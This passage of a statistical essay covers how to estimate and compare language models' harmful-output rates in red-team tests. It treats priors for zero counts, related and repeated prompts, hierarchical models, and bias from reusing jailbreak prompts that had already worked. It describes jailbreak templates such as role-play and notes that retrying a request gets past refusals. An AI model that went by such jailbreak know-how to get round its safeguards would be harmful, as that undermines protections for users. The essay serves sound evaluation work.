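Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen have argued that the default should be the uniform prior, which they call the Bayes-Laplace prior. Their *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (2008) is about samples with no events, and *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009) supports the uniform prior among the non-informative candidates. In *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model* (2017), Tuyl makes a similar case for outcomes with more than two categories and finds that a proposed all-purpose default is inadequate when some counts are zero.

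One reason to distrust the Jeffreys prior here is that its density is infinite at zero. A sample with no harmful outputs also favours rates near zero, so the prior reinforces the data just where they are least informative. After 0 harmful outputs in 40, the Jeffreys 95% upper bound for model B is 4.7%. If the true rate is 5%, a sample of 40 contains no harmful outputs 13% of the time, and the bound is then too low. The nominal 95% bound therefore has at most 87% coverage at that rate, and its errors make the model look safer than it is. With the uniform prior, the bound is 7.0%, and the same kind of error occurs at most about 5% of the time.

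Agresti and Min, who also tested correlated and bell-shaped priors, by contrast prefer Jeffreys priors for comparing two rates. The two positions are compatible. A prior with more weight near zero lowers the upper bound for model B's rate, which is risky, but raises the upper end of the interval for the ratio, which is safer. An evaluator who wants to guard against underestimating harm would therefore do better with the uniform prior for a single rate and the Jeffreys prior for the upper end of a ratio. Using both priors is inconsistent as a statement of belief but makes sense if the aim is coverage.

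An older objection is that a uniform prior isn't neutral. Agresti and Hitchcock (2005) recount that R. A. Fisher challenged it in 1956 because uniform priors on other scales would give different results. The Jeffreys prior is uniform on the arcsine of the square root of the rate. A prior that is uniform on the log-odds scale gives an improper posterior when a model gave no harmful output.

In *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), Longjohn, Wu and colleagues sent each of 100 harmful JailbreakBench prompts to GPT-4o mini many times and estimated a refusal probability for each prompt. They chose a Jeffreys prior because they weakly expected a language model to refuse a given prompt either nearly always or almost never. In a separate study, where an AI judge chose between two models' answers, they used uniform priors because they had little idea which model the judge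 would prefer on each prompt.

Their reasoning supports a U-shaped prior for each prompt's probability of a harmful answer, but not for the harm rate, which is an average over a population of prompts. If a model always gives a harmful answer to 30% of prompts and never to the rest, every prompt's probability is 0 or 1 while the harm rate is 30%.

### Priors that use real information

Winkler and colleagues reject both defaults for zero-numerator problems. Any symmetric prior puts half its probability on rates above 50%, which is equally unrealistic for a serious drug reaction and for harmful outputs from a well-defended model. They recommend basing the prior on existing knowledge. In the contrast agent example, an older agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients. They set the prior mean to that figure, with a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients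 with no reaction, the 95% upper bound was 0.11%, compared with 1.8% under a uniform prior.

They also warn that deliberately cautious estimates can lead to a conclusion that isn't cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for a rare disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% using a conservatively high estimate of the false-positive rate, but 5.3% using their informed prior. The same problem can occur with ratios of harm rates. If an evaluator divides model A's observed 10% by model B's upper bound of 7.0%, the ratio is only 1.4, so the pessimistic estimate for model B makes model A look almost as safe.

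*Don't Pass@k* suggests using results from an older version of a model as the prior for a newer one, or from a base model as the prior for its fine-tuned version. Suppose the previous version of model B gave 2 harmful outputs in 200 comparable prompts. Adding these results to a uniform prior makes the posterior Beta(3,239) after the new clean sample. The probability that model B is worse than model A drops from 2.75% to about 0.1%, and the interval for the ratio becomes roughly 2.5 to 50.

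This is a big improvement if the old results are still relevant. But safety training may have reduced the rate since then, or fine-tuning for another purpose may have raised it. The old data contain five times as many prompts as the new test, so they would dominate the estimate even if they no longer applied. With 12 harmful outputs in the earlier 200, the posterior mean for the new version would be 5.4%, even though it produced none in the new test. An evaluator can count each old prompt as a fraction of a new one, but choosing the fraction also takes judgement.

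Bowyer and colleagues avoid informative priors because, they argue, the information needed for a good one is usually unavailable or unreliable, and an arbitrary choice can introduce bias. Their uniform priors are meant to let the benchmark results alone determine the error bars. But when a model gives no harmful output, the results aren't enough to do this, and a uniform prior is also an assumption about rates that the test couldn't measure.

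### Linking the two models' priors

All the priors so far treat the two rates as independent. If an evaluator learned that model A's rate was 10%, independent uniform priors would still give a 90% chance that model B's was higher. That is hard to believe for two models from the same developer or two versions of one model. In *The 2×2 table*, Howard (1998) argues that dependent priors are usually more appropriate for comparing two proportions. His suggested standard prior is more conservative than Fisher's exact test for small numbers of observations and less conservative for larger ones.

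Dablander, Huth and colleagues (2021), in *A Puzzle of Proportions*, examine a linked prior on the log-odds scale. It describes the two rates by their average log-odds $\beta$ and the log of their odds ratio $\psi$, so that

$$\log\frac{p_A}{1-p_A}=\beta+\frac{\psi}{2},\qquad \log\frac{p_B}{1-p_B}=\beta-\frac{\psi}{2}.$$

By default, both $\beta$ and $\psi$ have normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The two rates share $\beta$, so evidence that one is low makes the other more likely to be low. A standard deviation of 2 for $\psi$ would remove this link, and a larger one would reverse it.

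Their main results concern Bayes factors, which here compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data, one that the rates are exactly equal and one that they differ. Across 39 comparisons from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the median Bayes factor in favour of equality was 12.3 with independent uniform priors and 4.8 with linked ones. When neither of two groups of 100 has any events, the Bayes factors are 50.75 and 1.40. Independent priors make large differences more probable in advance, so two clean results count as strong evidence that the rates are identical. In a trial of aspirin with about 11,000 people in each group, there were 26 fatal heart attacks on placebo and 10 on aspirin. The Bayes factor favoured no effect by about 20 to 1 with independent priors, but favoured an effect by about 5 to 1 with linked priors.

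In the running example, with independent uniform priors, the Bayes factor is 1.2 in favour of equal harm rates, even though the posterior probability that model A is worse is 97%. Both calculations are correct. The posterior probability is calculated on the assumption that the rates differ, so it concerns only the direction of the difference. The Bayes factor compares equal rates with different rates, and it gives less support to a difference here because the priors put most of their weight on gaps much larger than 10 points.

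Dablander and colleagues found that posterior intervals, unlike Bayes factors, hardly changed between the two kinds of prior. But most of their data came from large trials, and the prior has far more influence when a model gives no harmful output on 40 prompts. Their default priors would also suit red-teaming poorly, because they give a harm rate below 2% a probability of only about 0.025%, compared with 2% under the uniform prior. An evaluator would need to centre the prior on $\beta$ on a much lower value. The prior on $\psi$ also matters. A standard deviation of 1 puts 95% of the probability on odds ratios between about 1/7 and 7, which would greatly lower the upper end of the interval, again because of an assumption about model B that an evaluator can't check with a clean sample.

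### Could a developer choose a favourable prior?

A developer could pick the prior that favors its own model and cite respectable references to defend the choice. The maker of model B would prefer Jeffreys priors, which halve model B's estimated harm rate and make its lead over model A look clear. The maker of model A would prefer the Fisher-equivalent pair, under which the result is inconclusive.

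The usual safeguard is to fix the prior before running any prompts, which prevents anyone from trying several priors and publishing the most flattering result. This protection is limited because a developer that has tested its model internally already expects no harmful outputs and knows which prior would make that result look best. The choice of prior is more credible if an outside evaluator makes it, or if every developer in a comparison has to use the same one.

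Another option is to report the result under several priors. For the running example, an evaluator could report that the probability of model B being worse is 1.3%, 2.7% or 5.8% depending on the prior, and that the data are borderline. If model A had given six harmful outputs, the intervals under all three pairs of priors in the table above would exclude zero, so the choice among them would not change the verdict. However, a rule that requires every prior to agree is only as sensitive as the most cautious prior on the list. The evaluator also has to fix the list in advance, because a hostile reader can always add a prior extreme enough to break the agreement.

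For the ratio, the evaluator can report a lower bound without an upper one. A one-sided 95% bound is about 1.3 with uniform priors and 1.8 with Jeffreys priors, while the method that conditions on the four harmful outputs gives 0.90. These bounds differ by a factor of two, whereas the upper ends differ by a factor of 45. A statement such as "model A's harm rate is at least 1.3 times model B's" also sets no upper limit on the ratio, so the impossibility theorems don't rule it out.

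For such a bound, the evaluator has to choose the numerator model before the test, because choosing the worse-looking model afterwards roughly doubles the chance of a false alarm when the models are equally safe. If the numerator model gives no harmful output, the bound should be zero, because a posterior bound would be slightly above zero and would exceed the true ratio whenever that model's harm rate was low enough.

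## What if prompts are related, repeated or shared by both models?

The intervals so far assume that the 80 outputs in the running example are independent. Red-team outputs rarely are, because testers fill one jailbreak template with several harmful requests, run each prompt more than once, and give both models the same list. Outputs from related or repeated prompts carry less information than the same number of independent outputs, but using the same prompts for both models can make the comparison more precise.

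### Related prompts

Suppose testers built the 40 prompts from 8 templates, such as a role-play or a fake research request, and filled each one with five different harmful tasks. A model that falls for the role-play once will probably fall for it again. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the labels of two prompts from the same template. If the harm rate is $p$ and one prompt from a template has drawn a harmful output, the chance that another does so is

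$$p+\rho(1-p).$$

With a harm rate of 10% and $\rho=0.5$, this is 55%.

For $n$ prompts in groups of $m$, each label has variance $p(1-p)$ and a covariance of $\rho\,p(1-p)$ with each of the $m-1$ others in its group. The variance of the observed share of harmful outputs is therefore

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

The term in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of prompts by it gives the effective number of prompts. Here the design effect is $1+4\times0.5=3$, so the 40 prompts give about as much information as 13 independent ones. The effective number would be 40 at $\rho=0$ and only 8, one for each template, at $\rho=1$.

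When groups differ in size, $m$ becomes the sum of the squared group sizes divided by $n$, which gives large groups more weight. If 26 of the 40 prompts reword one jailbreak and the other 14 are unrelated, the design effect at $\rho=0.5$ is about 9, and the sample gives as much information as 4 to 5 independent prompts.

Dividing all the counts in the running example by three gives a rough correction, leaving 1.33 harmful outputs in 13.3 prompts for model A and none in 13.3 for model B. With uniform priors, the posterior probability that model B is worse rises from 2.75% to about 19%. This assumes that the same correlation applies to model B, which can't be checked from its results because it produced no harmful outputs.

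The evidence also depends on how model A's four failures are spread across templates. If they come from four different templates, the usual analysis-of-variance estimate of $\rho$ is −0.09, so there is no sign of grouping. If all four come from one template, the estimate is 0.75 and the design effect is 4. The sample is then equivalent to 10 independent prompts, and the probability that model B is worse is 24%. Counting templates instead of prompts, with one bad template in 8 against none in 8, gives almost the same probability. A permutation test that shuffles whole templates between the models gives no evidence of a difference. Only one of the 16 combinations of model and template is bad, so every shuffle produces a difference of the same size.

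Even a tiny correlation within groups matters when the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. It counted a gap as unresolved if the test was too small to detect a gap of that size 80% of the time. Four of the nine gaps were unresolved when the questions were treated as independent, and six when they were grouped by subject. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, the correlation was only 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject the design effect was 31.5. Grouping reduced their 6.6-point gap from almost 15 standard errors to 2.6, which is still significant at the 5% level but below the 2.8 that Kotawala's criterion requires.

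The result depends on how the analyst draws the groups. Random groups brought the count back to four. Grouping questions by difficulty, measured from the ten models' own scores, left all nine gaps unresolved. Grouping by difficulty is hard to defend, because the design effect assumes that the groups in the test are a random sample from many possible groups, and nobody samples difficulty levels that way. If an evaluator only cares about these 14 subjects, differences between subjects aren't a source of error. The same is true of jailbreak templates if the evaluator only cares about the ones in the test, but attackers will invent new ones, so treating the templates as a sample usually makes more sense.

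### Repeated outputs

A model's output for a prompt usually varies from run to run, so evaluators often run each prompt several times. Suppose they run each of the 40 prompts five times and the correlation between two runs of the same prompt is 0.75. The design effect is $1+4\times0.75=4$, so the 200 outputs give as much information as 50 prompts run once each.

Suppose model A gives 20 harmful outputs in 200 and model B gives none. Entering these counts into the binomial formula gives a probability of about 3 in 10 million that model B is worse. Scaling the counts down to 50 prompts gives 1.3%, about half the probability from a single run.

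However, the 200 outputs provide far more information if the evaluator only wants to know how the models behave on these 40 prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions similar to those in the set. The same distinction applies to harm rates.

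Give each prompt $i$ its own probability $\theta_i$ of drawing a harmful output, and let these probabilities vary across the population with mean $p$ and variance $\rho\,p(1-p)$. For $N$ prompts with $m$ runs each, the observed share has variance

$$\frac{\rho\,p(1-p)}{N}+\frac{(1-\rho)\,p(1-p)}{Nm}.$$

The first term comes from the choice of prompts and the second from the randomness of the outputs. More runs shrink only the second term. When the target is the average of $\theta_i$ over the fixed set, the first term drops out, because every repeat of the evaluation would use the same prompts. With 40 prompts and $\rho=0.75$, the outputs give the same precision as this many independent prompts:

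| Runs per prompt | Outputs | For the population | For the fixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 160 |
| 5 | 200 | 50 | 800 |
| 25 | 1,000 | 53 | 4,000 |
| No limit | No limit | 53 | No limit |

NIST's *New Report* summarises work by Keller and colleagues, who found the same pattern when they tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. The textbook standard error gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. An evaluator who runs each prompt once can't use the narrower interval, because one output per prompt doesn't show how much of the variation is between prompts.

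The correlation can differ a lot between tests with the same average score. Keller and colleagues found that a set of models averaged about 83% both on reading small tables and on spotting invalid arguments. Results on each table question were more consistent from run to run, and the table questions differed more from one another, so repeating them would add less information about the population.

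The choice of target matters most when no harmful outputs are observed. If model B gives no harmful output in five runs of each of 40 prompts, the 95% upper bound on its average harm probability over those prompts is 1.5%, however unevenly the probabilities are spread among them. The bound for the population of prompts could be as high as 7.2%, which happens when each prompt either always or never draws a harmful output, because the extra runs then add no information.

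Kotawala points out that, without a population of prompts, the gap between two models on a given list is a fixed quantity and no hypothesis test is needed. That is true if each model always gives the same output to a prompt. When outputs vary, the gap measured on a fixed list still has sampling error. The gap on a fixed list is a reasonable thing to estimate when checking whether a new version of a model has got worse on known attacks. Claims about deployment require a population of prompts, and prompts that testers chose because they had already worked are a poor sample of that population.

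Cost determines how many runs are worthwhile. If writing a prompt costs $c$ times as much as running and grading it once, the most precise estimate of the population rate for a given budget comes from about

$$m=\sqrt{c\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

runs per prompt. With $c=100$ and $\rho=0.75$, this is about six. Six runs reduce the variance by only 17% compared with spending the same money on single runs of more prompts. Evaluators also have little evidence about intervals for repeated runs. Arawjo's software includes versions of the Wilson and Bonett-Price intervals for such data, but he leaves their validation to future work.

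### What repeated runs reveal about single prompts

Longjohn and colleagues chose the fixed set as their target. In their JailbreakBench study, they instructed GPT-4o mini in each request to begin its answer with a sentence agreeing to help. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, the model refused 98 of the 100 prompts. They then collected up to 50 randomly generated outputs per prompt.

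Longjohn and colleagues used each prompt's posterior under a Jeffreys prior to estimate how many prompts had a refusal probability above 95%, and the most likely number was 94. About four prompts that looked safe under greedy decoding therefore had at least a 5% chance of getting past the model on any one attempt, and at least one prompt in the set was almost never refused. A user who can retry a request would benefit from both weaknesses.

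Ten outputs per prompt were too few for this question. If the model refuses a prompt ten times out of ten, the posterior probability that the prompt's refusal rate is above the 95% threshold is only about 70%. After 50 refusals out of 50, the probability is about 98%.

They also tried running whichever prompt's next output would most reduce the uncertainty in the count. This required fewer outputs in their study of an AI judge's preferences, but it made no significant difference for refusals, because most prompts behaved alike and needed similar numbers of runs.

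All of this requires only direct sampling from Beta distributions, but Longjohn and colleagues note that their conclusions apply only to the prompts in the benchmark. Their statistical model also treats those prompts as independent, so a refusal of one request doesn't inform the estimate for a similar one.

Separate priors also cause a problem when each prompt is run only a few times. Suppose an evaluator gives each of model B's 40 prompts its own uniform prior, runs each prompt once and gets no harmful outputs. Each prompt's harm probability then has a Beta(1,2) posterior with a mean of one third, and the average over the 40 prompts has a 95% interval of about 26% to 41%. The interval is this high because each prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary harmful output and one imaginary harmless output to its prompt.

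A milder version of this problem appears in the work of Llewellyn and colleagues, who ran each prompt 25 times. On a set of coding prompts, the observed success rate was 4%, but using a separate uniform prior for each prompt gave an estimate of 7% for both models they tested. For one model, the 95% interval was 6% to 9%, which excludes the observed rate. A hierarchical model fixes this by having the prompts share a prior, which it estimates from the data.

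### Shared prompts

If both models receive the same 40 prompts, each prompt has one of four joint outcomes. In the running example, the counts are:

| | B harmful | B not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **A harmful** | 0 | 4 |
| **A not harmful** | 0 | 36 |

The difference in harm rates depends only on the two outcomes where the models disagree:

$$p_A-p_B=P(\text{only A harmful})-P(\text{only B harmful}).$$

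A flat Dirichlet prior treats every possible set of four probabilities as equally likely. The posterior is then a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are the four counts plus one, which are 1, 5, 1 and 37. Among prompts on which exactly one model is harmful, the share where it is model A has a Beta(5,1) posterior. The probability that model A is worse is therefore

$$1-\left(\tfrac12\right)^5=0.97.$$

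The 95% interval for the difference is −0.5 to 20.6 points, close to the interval of −0.2 to 21.3 points from independent uniform priors. Direct sampling is enough here too.

The flat Dirichlet prior implies a Beta(2,2) prior for each model's own rate. This puts little weight near zero and raises the posterior mean for model B from 2.4% to 4.5%. Setting all four prior parameters to one half instead gives each model's rate a uniform prior. The probability that model B is worse then falls from 3.1% to 1.5%, so the interval excludes zero. For a p-value, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which also uses only the disagreements. It gives 0.06, so the result stays borderline.

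Pairing adds little in the running example because model B has no harmful outputs, so the two models' totals already determine the whole table. It helps more when both models fail. Suppose model A gives harmful outputs on 10 of 40 prompts and model B on 6 of the same 40. If model A also fails on all 6 of those prompts, there are four prompts where only model A fails and none where only model B does, and the probability that model B is worse is again 3%. If the two models never fail on the same prompt, model A alone fails on 10 and model B alone on 6, and the probability is 17%. An analysis that ignores the pairing gives about 14% in both cases.

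Pairing can greatly reduce the number of questions needed on capability benchmarks. In Kotawala's 40 comparisons among five open models on four tasks, an unpaired analysis needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. Pairing helps less when comparing a weak model with a well-defended one, because the share of prompts that defeat both can't exceed the lower harm rate. If the harm rates are 10% and 1%, pairing can reduce the variance of the difference by at most 18%, even when every prompt that defeats the second model also defeats the first.

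Treating shared prompts as separate is therefore usually a safe mistake. It makes the interval too wide if the models tend to fail on the same prompts, and too narrow if they tend to fail on different ones. In the second case, at failure rates of 10% and 1%, the variance is too low by at most about 2%.

Sharing prompts can also cancel some of the dependence within templates. A template that is equally effective against both models raises both harm rates, so its effect largely cancels in the difference. Kotawala therefore calculates the design effect from the paired differences, and the median correlation within subjects was only 0.001. The effect doesn't cancel when a template works on just one model. This is a concern in the running example, where a single role-play could account for all four of model A's failures.

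### A model for all three kinds of dependence

A hierarchical model can represent related, repeated and shared prompts together. Write $p_{Mi}$ for the probability that model $M$ gives a harmful output to prompt $i$, which belongs to template $g$. A suitable model for the log-odds is

$$\log\frac{p_{Mi}}{1-p_{Mi}}=\alpha_M+t_g+d_{Mg}+u_i,$$

$$t_g\sim N(0,\tau^2),\qquad d_{Mg}\sim N(0,\delta^2),\qquad u_i\sim N(0,\sigma^2).$$

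Here $\alpha_M$ is the model's general tendency to give harmful outputs, $t_g$ is the template's strength against both models, and $u_i$ is the individual prompt's strength. The term $d_{Mg}$ allows a template to work better on one model than on the other. Without it, every template in the statistical model would have the same effect on both models' log-odds, and the interval for the contrast would be too narrow. Repeated runs of a prompt share the same $p_{Mi}$.

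The standard deviations $\tau$, $\delta$ and $\sigma$ control how much each group's estimate depends on data from the other groups. If $\tau$ is small, the data from all the templates combine into one estimate, whereas if it is large, each template's estimate depends mostly on its own data. Because $\tau$ is unknown, it has its own prior, and the posterior pulls each template's estimate part of the way towards the average. Statisticians call this partial pooling, or shrinkage.

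Even this small example has 69 unknowns: two general tendencies, 8 template effects, 16 combinations of model and template, 40 prompt effects and three spreads. To get a posterior for the contrast, the evaluator must average over the other unknowns, and combining normal effects with the log-odds formula gives an integral with no closed form. A grid with ten values for each unknown would need $10^{69}$ points. A Markov chain avoids the grid by drawing complete sets of the 69 values, and the evaluator calculates the contrast from each set.

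That calculation depends on the target. For the fixed set, in each draw, the evaluator averages $p_{Mi}$ over the 40 prompts. For the population, they average over new templates and prompts drawn from the fitted normal distributions. Converting $\alpha_M$ directly into a rate gives neither average. If $\alpha_M$ corresponds to 1% and the three effects have a combined standard deviation of 2, the average harm rate over the population is about 4.4%, because a few very effective prompts account for most of the harm.

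Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models, which have the same structure. NIST reports that, when well specified, these models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simpler methods, and with narrower intervals, but they need more assumptions about how questions vary. They also estimate the difficulty of each question, which can expose faults in a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, difficulty for the language models was only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels.

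### HiBayES

Luettgau and colleagues built HiBayES around models of this kind and demonstrated it on three sets of results. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated Claude's accuracy at 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Its overall estimate was midway between the two, while the plain average of all answers was closer to the reasoning accuracy because that domain had more questions. The hierarchical estimate weights the domains equally and the plain average weights the questions equally, so an evaluator has to decide which population matters.

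The second example compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, two in each domain. On two of the benchmarks, both the hierarchical model and ordinary t-tests showed a difference between Claude and GPT-4o.

The third is closer to a repeated red-team test. Four models attempted each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, about ten times in each configuration. For most tasks, a model either passed every attempt or failed every one. Luettgau and colleagues gave each task an effect shared across models and let the success probability in each configuration vary around its predicted value, following a Beta distribution. This fitted the data better than a binomial model without the extra variation.

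Luettgau and colleagues recommend the framework for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, but these examples are much larger. The smallest of the four benchmarks in the second example has 257 questions, and the GAIA data contain 11,650 attempts. The examples also use real results, whose true rates are unknown, so they don't measure coverage. HiBayES may work well on a few dozen red-team prompts, but these examples can't establish that.

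### Finding the groups automatically

Testers don't always record which prompts are related. Llewellyn and colleagues infer this from the text by converting each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouping prompts with similar embeddings. All 15 benchmarks and subsets they examined, including three parts of HarmBench, were more clustered than randomly placed points would be.

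The number of clusters has a prior centred on about half the number of prompts. Every prompt in a cluster has the same success probability, with a uniform prior, and the overall rate is the plain average of the clusters' rates. The tests used four attack sets from Garak, a tool for probing the security of language models, on two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, and measured how well each method predicted held-out data. Clustering reduced the average error by 4% to 73%, and its results were close to those from hand-labelled groups.

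There were 1.3 to 5.6 times as many prompts as clusters. Llewellyn and colleagues treat the number of clusters as the effective number of independent samples, which is equivalent to setting the correlation within clusters to 1. The 8 templates in the running example would then count as 8 independent prompts instead of 13.

On one attack set, clustering changed the comparison between the models:

| Success rate on the ANSI escape set | Mamba-2.8B | Pythia-2.8B |
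|---|---|---|
| Observed share, textbook interval | 31% (22% to 40%) | 21% (13% to 28%) |
| With clustering | 26% (24% to 28%) | 24% (24% to 24%) |

The ten-point gap shrinks to two points because every cluster now counts equally, whatever its size. This correction is sensible if testers happened to write many versions of one attack, but it would make the estimate less realistic if real attackers also favour that attack.

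Clustering narrows the intervals, although correcting for dependence would normally widen an interval for the population of attacks. The method averages over the clusters in the benchmark and doesn't account for a new sample of attacks having different clusters. Its intervals therefore describe something close to a fixed set of prompts, for which 25 runs per prompt give high precision. The main results measure prediction error and fit, not coverage, so they don't show that these intervals would contain the true value for a population of attacks at the stated rate.

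### Too few templates to estimate the spread

A hierarchical model that treats templates as a sample has to estimate how much they vary, and eight templates are too few to estimate this precisely. Even if the evaluator knew each template's effect exactly, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation would run from about 0.66 to 2.0 times the estimate. In practice, the evaluator has only five labels per template for each model, and no harmful outputs in five is compatible with any success rate from zero to a third. If model B produced no harmful outputs at all, the evaluator can't tell from its labels whether its weaknesses vary between templates.

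The prior on the spread then largely determines the width of the interval. With eight templates, the model-specific effects $d_{Mg}$ contribute a standard deviation of $\delta/2$ to the log of the odds ratio between the two models. Taken alone, they stretch the 95% interval for the odds ratio by these factors in each direction:

| Spread of model-specific template effects, $\delta$ | Factor |
|---|---|
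| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 7.1 |

With forty prompts and four harmful outputs, an evaluator can hardly distinguish between these values. An evaluator who picks a prior concentrated near 0.1 nearly assumes that the templates don't matter, and will get almost the same interval as if the prompts were independent.

The first two HiBayES examples use such a prior. The spread between domains has a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1, which puts 95% of its probability below 0.2. The two domains in the first example differed by about 1.8 in log-odds, far more than this prior would suggest. The example's 8,025 answers were enough to override the prior, but a few dozen red-team prompts wouldn't be. The second example uses the same prior for the spread between models, and this prior gives less than a 1% chance that their overall odds differ by more than a factor of two. In a small red-team comparison,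 it would pull the two models' estimated rates together almost regardless of the results.

A small spread also makes sampling harder. When $\tau$ is 0.05, all eight template effects must be close to zero. A random-walk proposal that changes each of them by about 0.1 lowers the log density by 16 on average, so the chain almost never accepts it. Steps short enough to be accepted there explore far too slowly when $\tau$ is 1. A random-walk chain can miss the region of small spreads or get stuck in it for thousands of steps, and either problem distorts the interval. The standard convergence checks may catch this if the evaluator applies them to the spread as well as the contrast.

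Luettgau and colleagues reduce the problem by rewriting each effect as the spread multiplied by a standard normal variable:

$$t_g=\tau z_g,\qquad z_g\sim N(0,1).$$

The chain then moves in $z_g$, whose scale stays the same when $\tau$ shrinks. This non-centred parameterisation works best when each group has little data, as in red-teaming. Together with the No-U-Turn Sampler, it usually makes the posterior manageable to sample, but it doesn't make the data more informative about $\tau$.

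An evaluator can estimate the spread from a larger earlier test that used similar templates, or report the contrast under several plausible spreads chosen in advance. Writing more templates helps more than adding prompts to existing ones. At a within-template correlation of 0.5, 40 prompts from 20 templates give about as much information as 27 independent prompts, twice as much as 40 prompts from eight templates would give.

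## What if the prompts were chosen because they worked?

A hierarchical model can allow for related prompts but still treats them, or at least their templates, as a random draw from some population. Red-teamers often try many prompts, keep the ones that produced a harmful output, and reuse them on other models. Such a collection proves that the failures exist, but *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that finding an input that triggers a failure doesn't establish how often the failure occurs.

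### A large difference between two equally safe models

Suppose a tester writes 400 candidate prompts, and models A and B each give a harmful output on 40 of them. The two sets of 40 are random and unrelated, and each model always answers a given prompt the same way. The tester screens the candidates on model A, keeps the 40 that worked, and runs both models on those. Model A gives a harmful output on all 40 and model B on about 4.

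With uniform priors, the posteriors are Beta(41,1) and Beta(5,37), and the 95% interval for the difference is 73 to 95 percentage points, even though the true difference is zero.

A Metropolis-Hastings chain would sample this posterior without trouble. R-hat would be close to one, and new data simulated from the fitted model would look just like the real data. All these checks compare the draws with the posterior or the posterior with the kept labels, and the kept labels are consistent with a model that is nearly always harmful. The error is in the likelihood, which leaves out the screening. For a prompt that the tester kept,

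$$P(\text{A harmful}\mid\text{kept},\,p_A)=\frac{P(\text{A harmful and kept}\mid p_A)}{P(\text{kept}\mid p_A)}=\frac{p_A}{p_A}=1.$$

The 40 failures have probability 1 whatever model A's harm rate is, so they give no information about that rate, and its posterior is the same as its prior. Model B's results are still informative here, but only because its failures are unrelated to model A's.

These are the intervals from different ways of collecting and analysing the data, using typical counts:

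| Data and analysis | Model A | Model B | 95% interval for the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept prompts, screening ignored | 40 in 40 | 4 in 40 | 73 to 95 |
| Kept prompts, screening modelled | no information | 4 in 40 | −11 to 87 |
| Screening log, plus model B on 40 random discards | 40 in 400 | 4 in 40 kept, 4 in 40 discarded | −12 to 6 |
| 40 fresh random prompts | 4 in 40 | 4 in 40 | −14 to 14 |
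| All 400 candidates | 40 in 400 | 40 in 400 | −4 to 4 |

Running model A again on the kept prompts doesn't solve the problem. If its outputs vary, the formula for related prompts, $p+\rho(1-p)$, also gives the chance that a prompt that produced a harmful output once will do so again. At a 10% harm rate and $\rho=0.75$, that chance is 77.5%, or an expected 31 of the 40 prompts. Real models share weaknesses, so model B would probably produce harmful outputs on more than 10% of the kept prompts. That would shrink the false difference between the models but exaggerate model B's harm rate too.

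### Repairing the analysis

The third row of the table shows what a log of the discarded prompts is worth. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, gives the identity behind it. The difference over all candidates is the difference on the kept prompts times their share, plus the difference on the excluded prompts times theirs. Here the kept tenth has a difference of 0.9. On the other nine tenths, model A is never harmful and model B is harmful 10% of the time, so

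$$0.1\times0.9+0.9\times(-0.1)=0.$$

The log contains model A's results on the discarded prompts, but the tester still has to run model B on some of them. Li recommends keeping a record of selection for each item, and labelling a sample of the excluded items when they are otherwise unobserved.

Weighting can also correct for selection if every candidate had a known, non-zero chance of being kept. If the tester had kept all of model A's failures and a random tenth of the other prompts, counting each prompt in that tenth ten times would restore the balance. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same principle to outputs. It samples from a version of the model steered towards a bad behaviour, such as sycophancy, and weights the samples to correct for the steering. This method was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size tested.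 Weighting cannot correct for a rule that discards every safe result, because no safe results are left to represent the discarded ones.

Selection preserves the ratio of harm rates, even without a log, if the tester screens candidates on both models and keeps those that broke at least one. This works because each model's harm rate among the kept prompts is its true rate divided by the share of candidates kept, which is the same for both models. The difference between the rates keeps its sign but grows. If the true rates are 10% and 5% and the models fail independently, the rates on the kept prompts are 69% and 34%.

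### Selection in published evaluations

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports harassment results for both selected and representative prompts. On difficult conversations built around cases that earlier models handled badly, the model scored 0.822, meaning about 18% of its outputs were unsafe. On conversations resembling ordinary traffic, the estimated rate was 0.056% of turns, some 300 times lower. OpenAI describes the second method as experimental, and the two figures have different denominators, but a sampling interval around either figure would be far too narrow to cover the gap.

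OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a comparison closer to the worked example. For one jailbreak test, attacker models wrote prompts intended to break earlier GPT models. The two older models in the table, GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI says is expected given how the prompts were made. The table's 95% confidence intervals don't account for the choice of prompts. Astra also did better against adaptive attackers that differed from those used in its training, which is better evidence of a real improvement, but the size of its lead on the fixed prompts is still hard to interpret.

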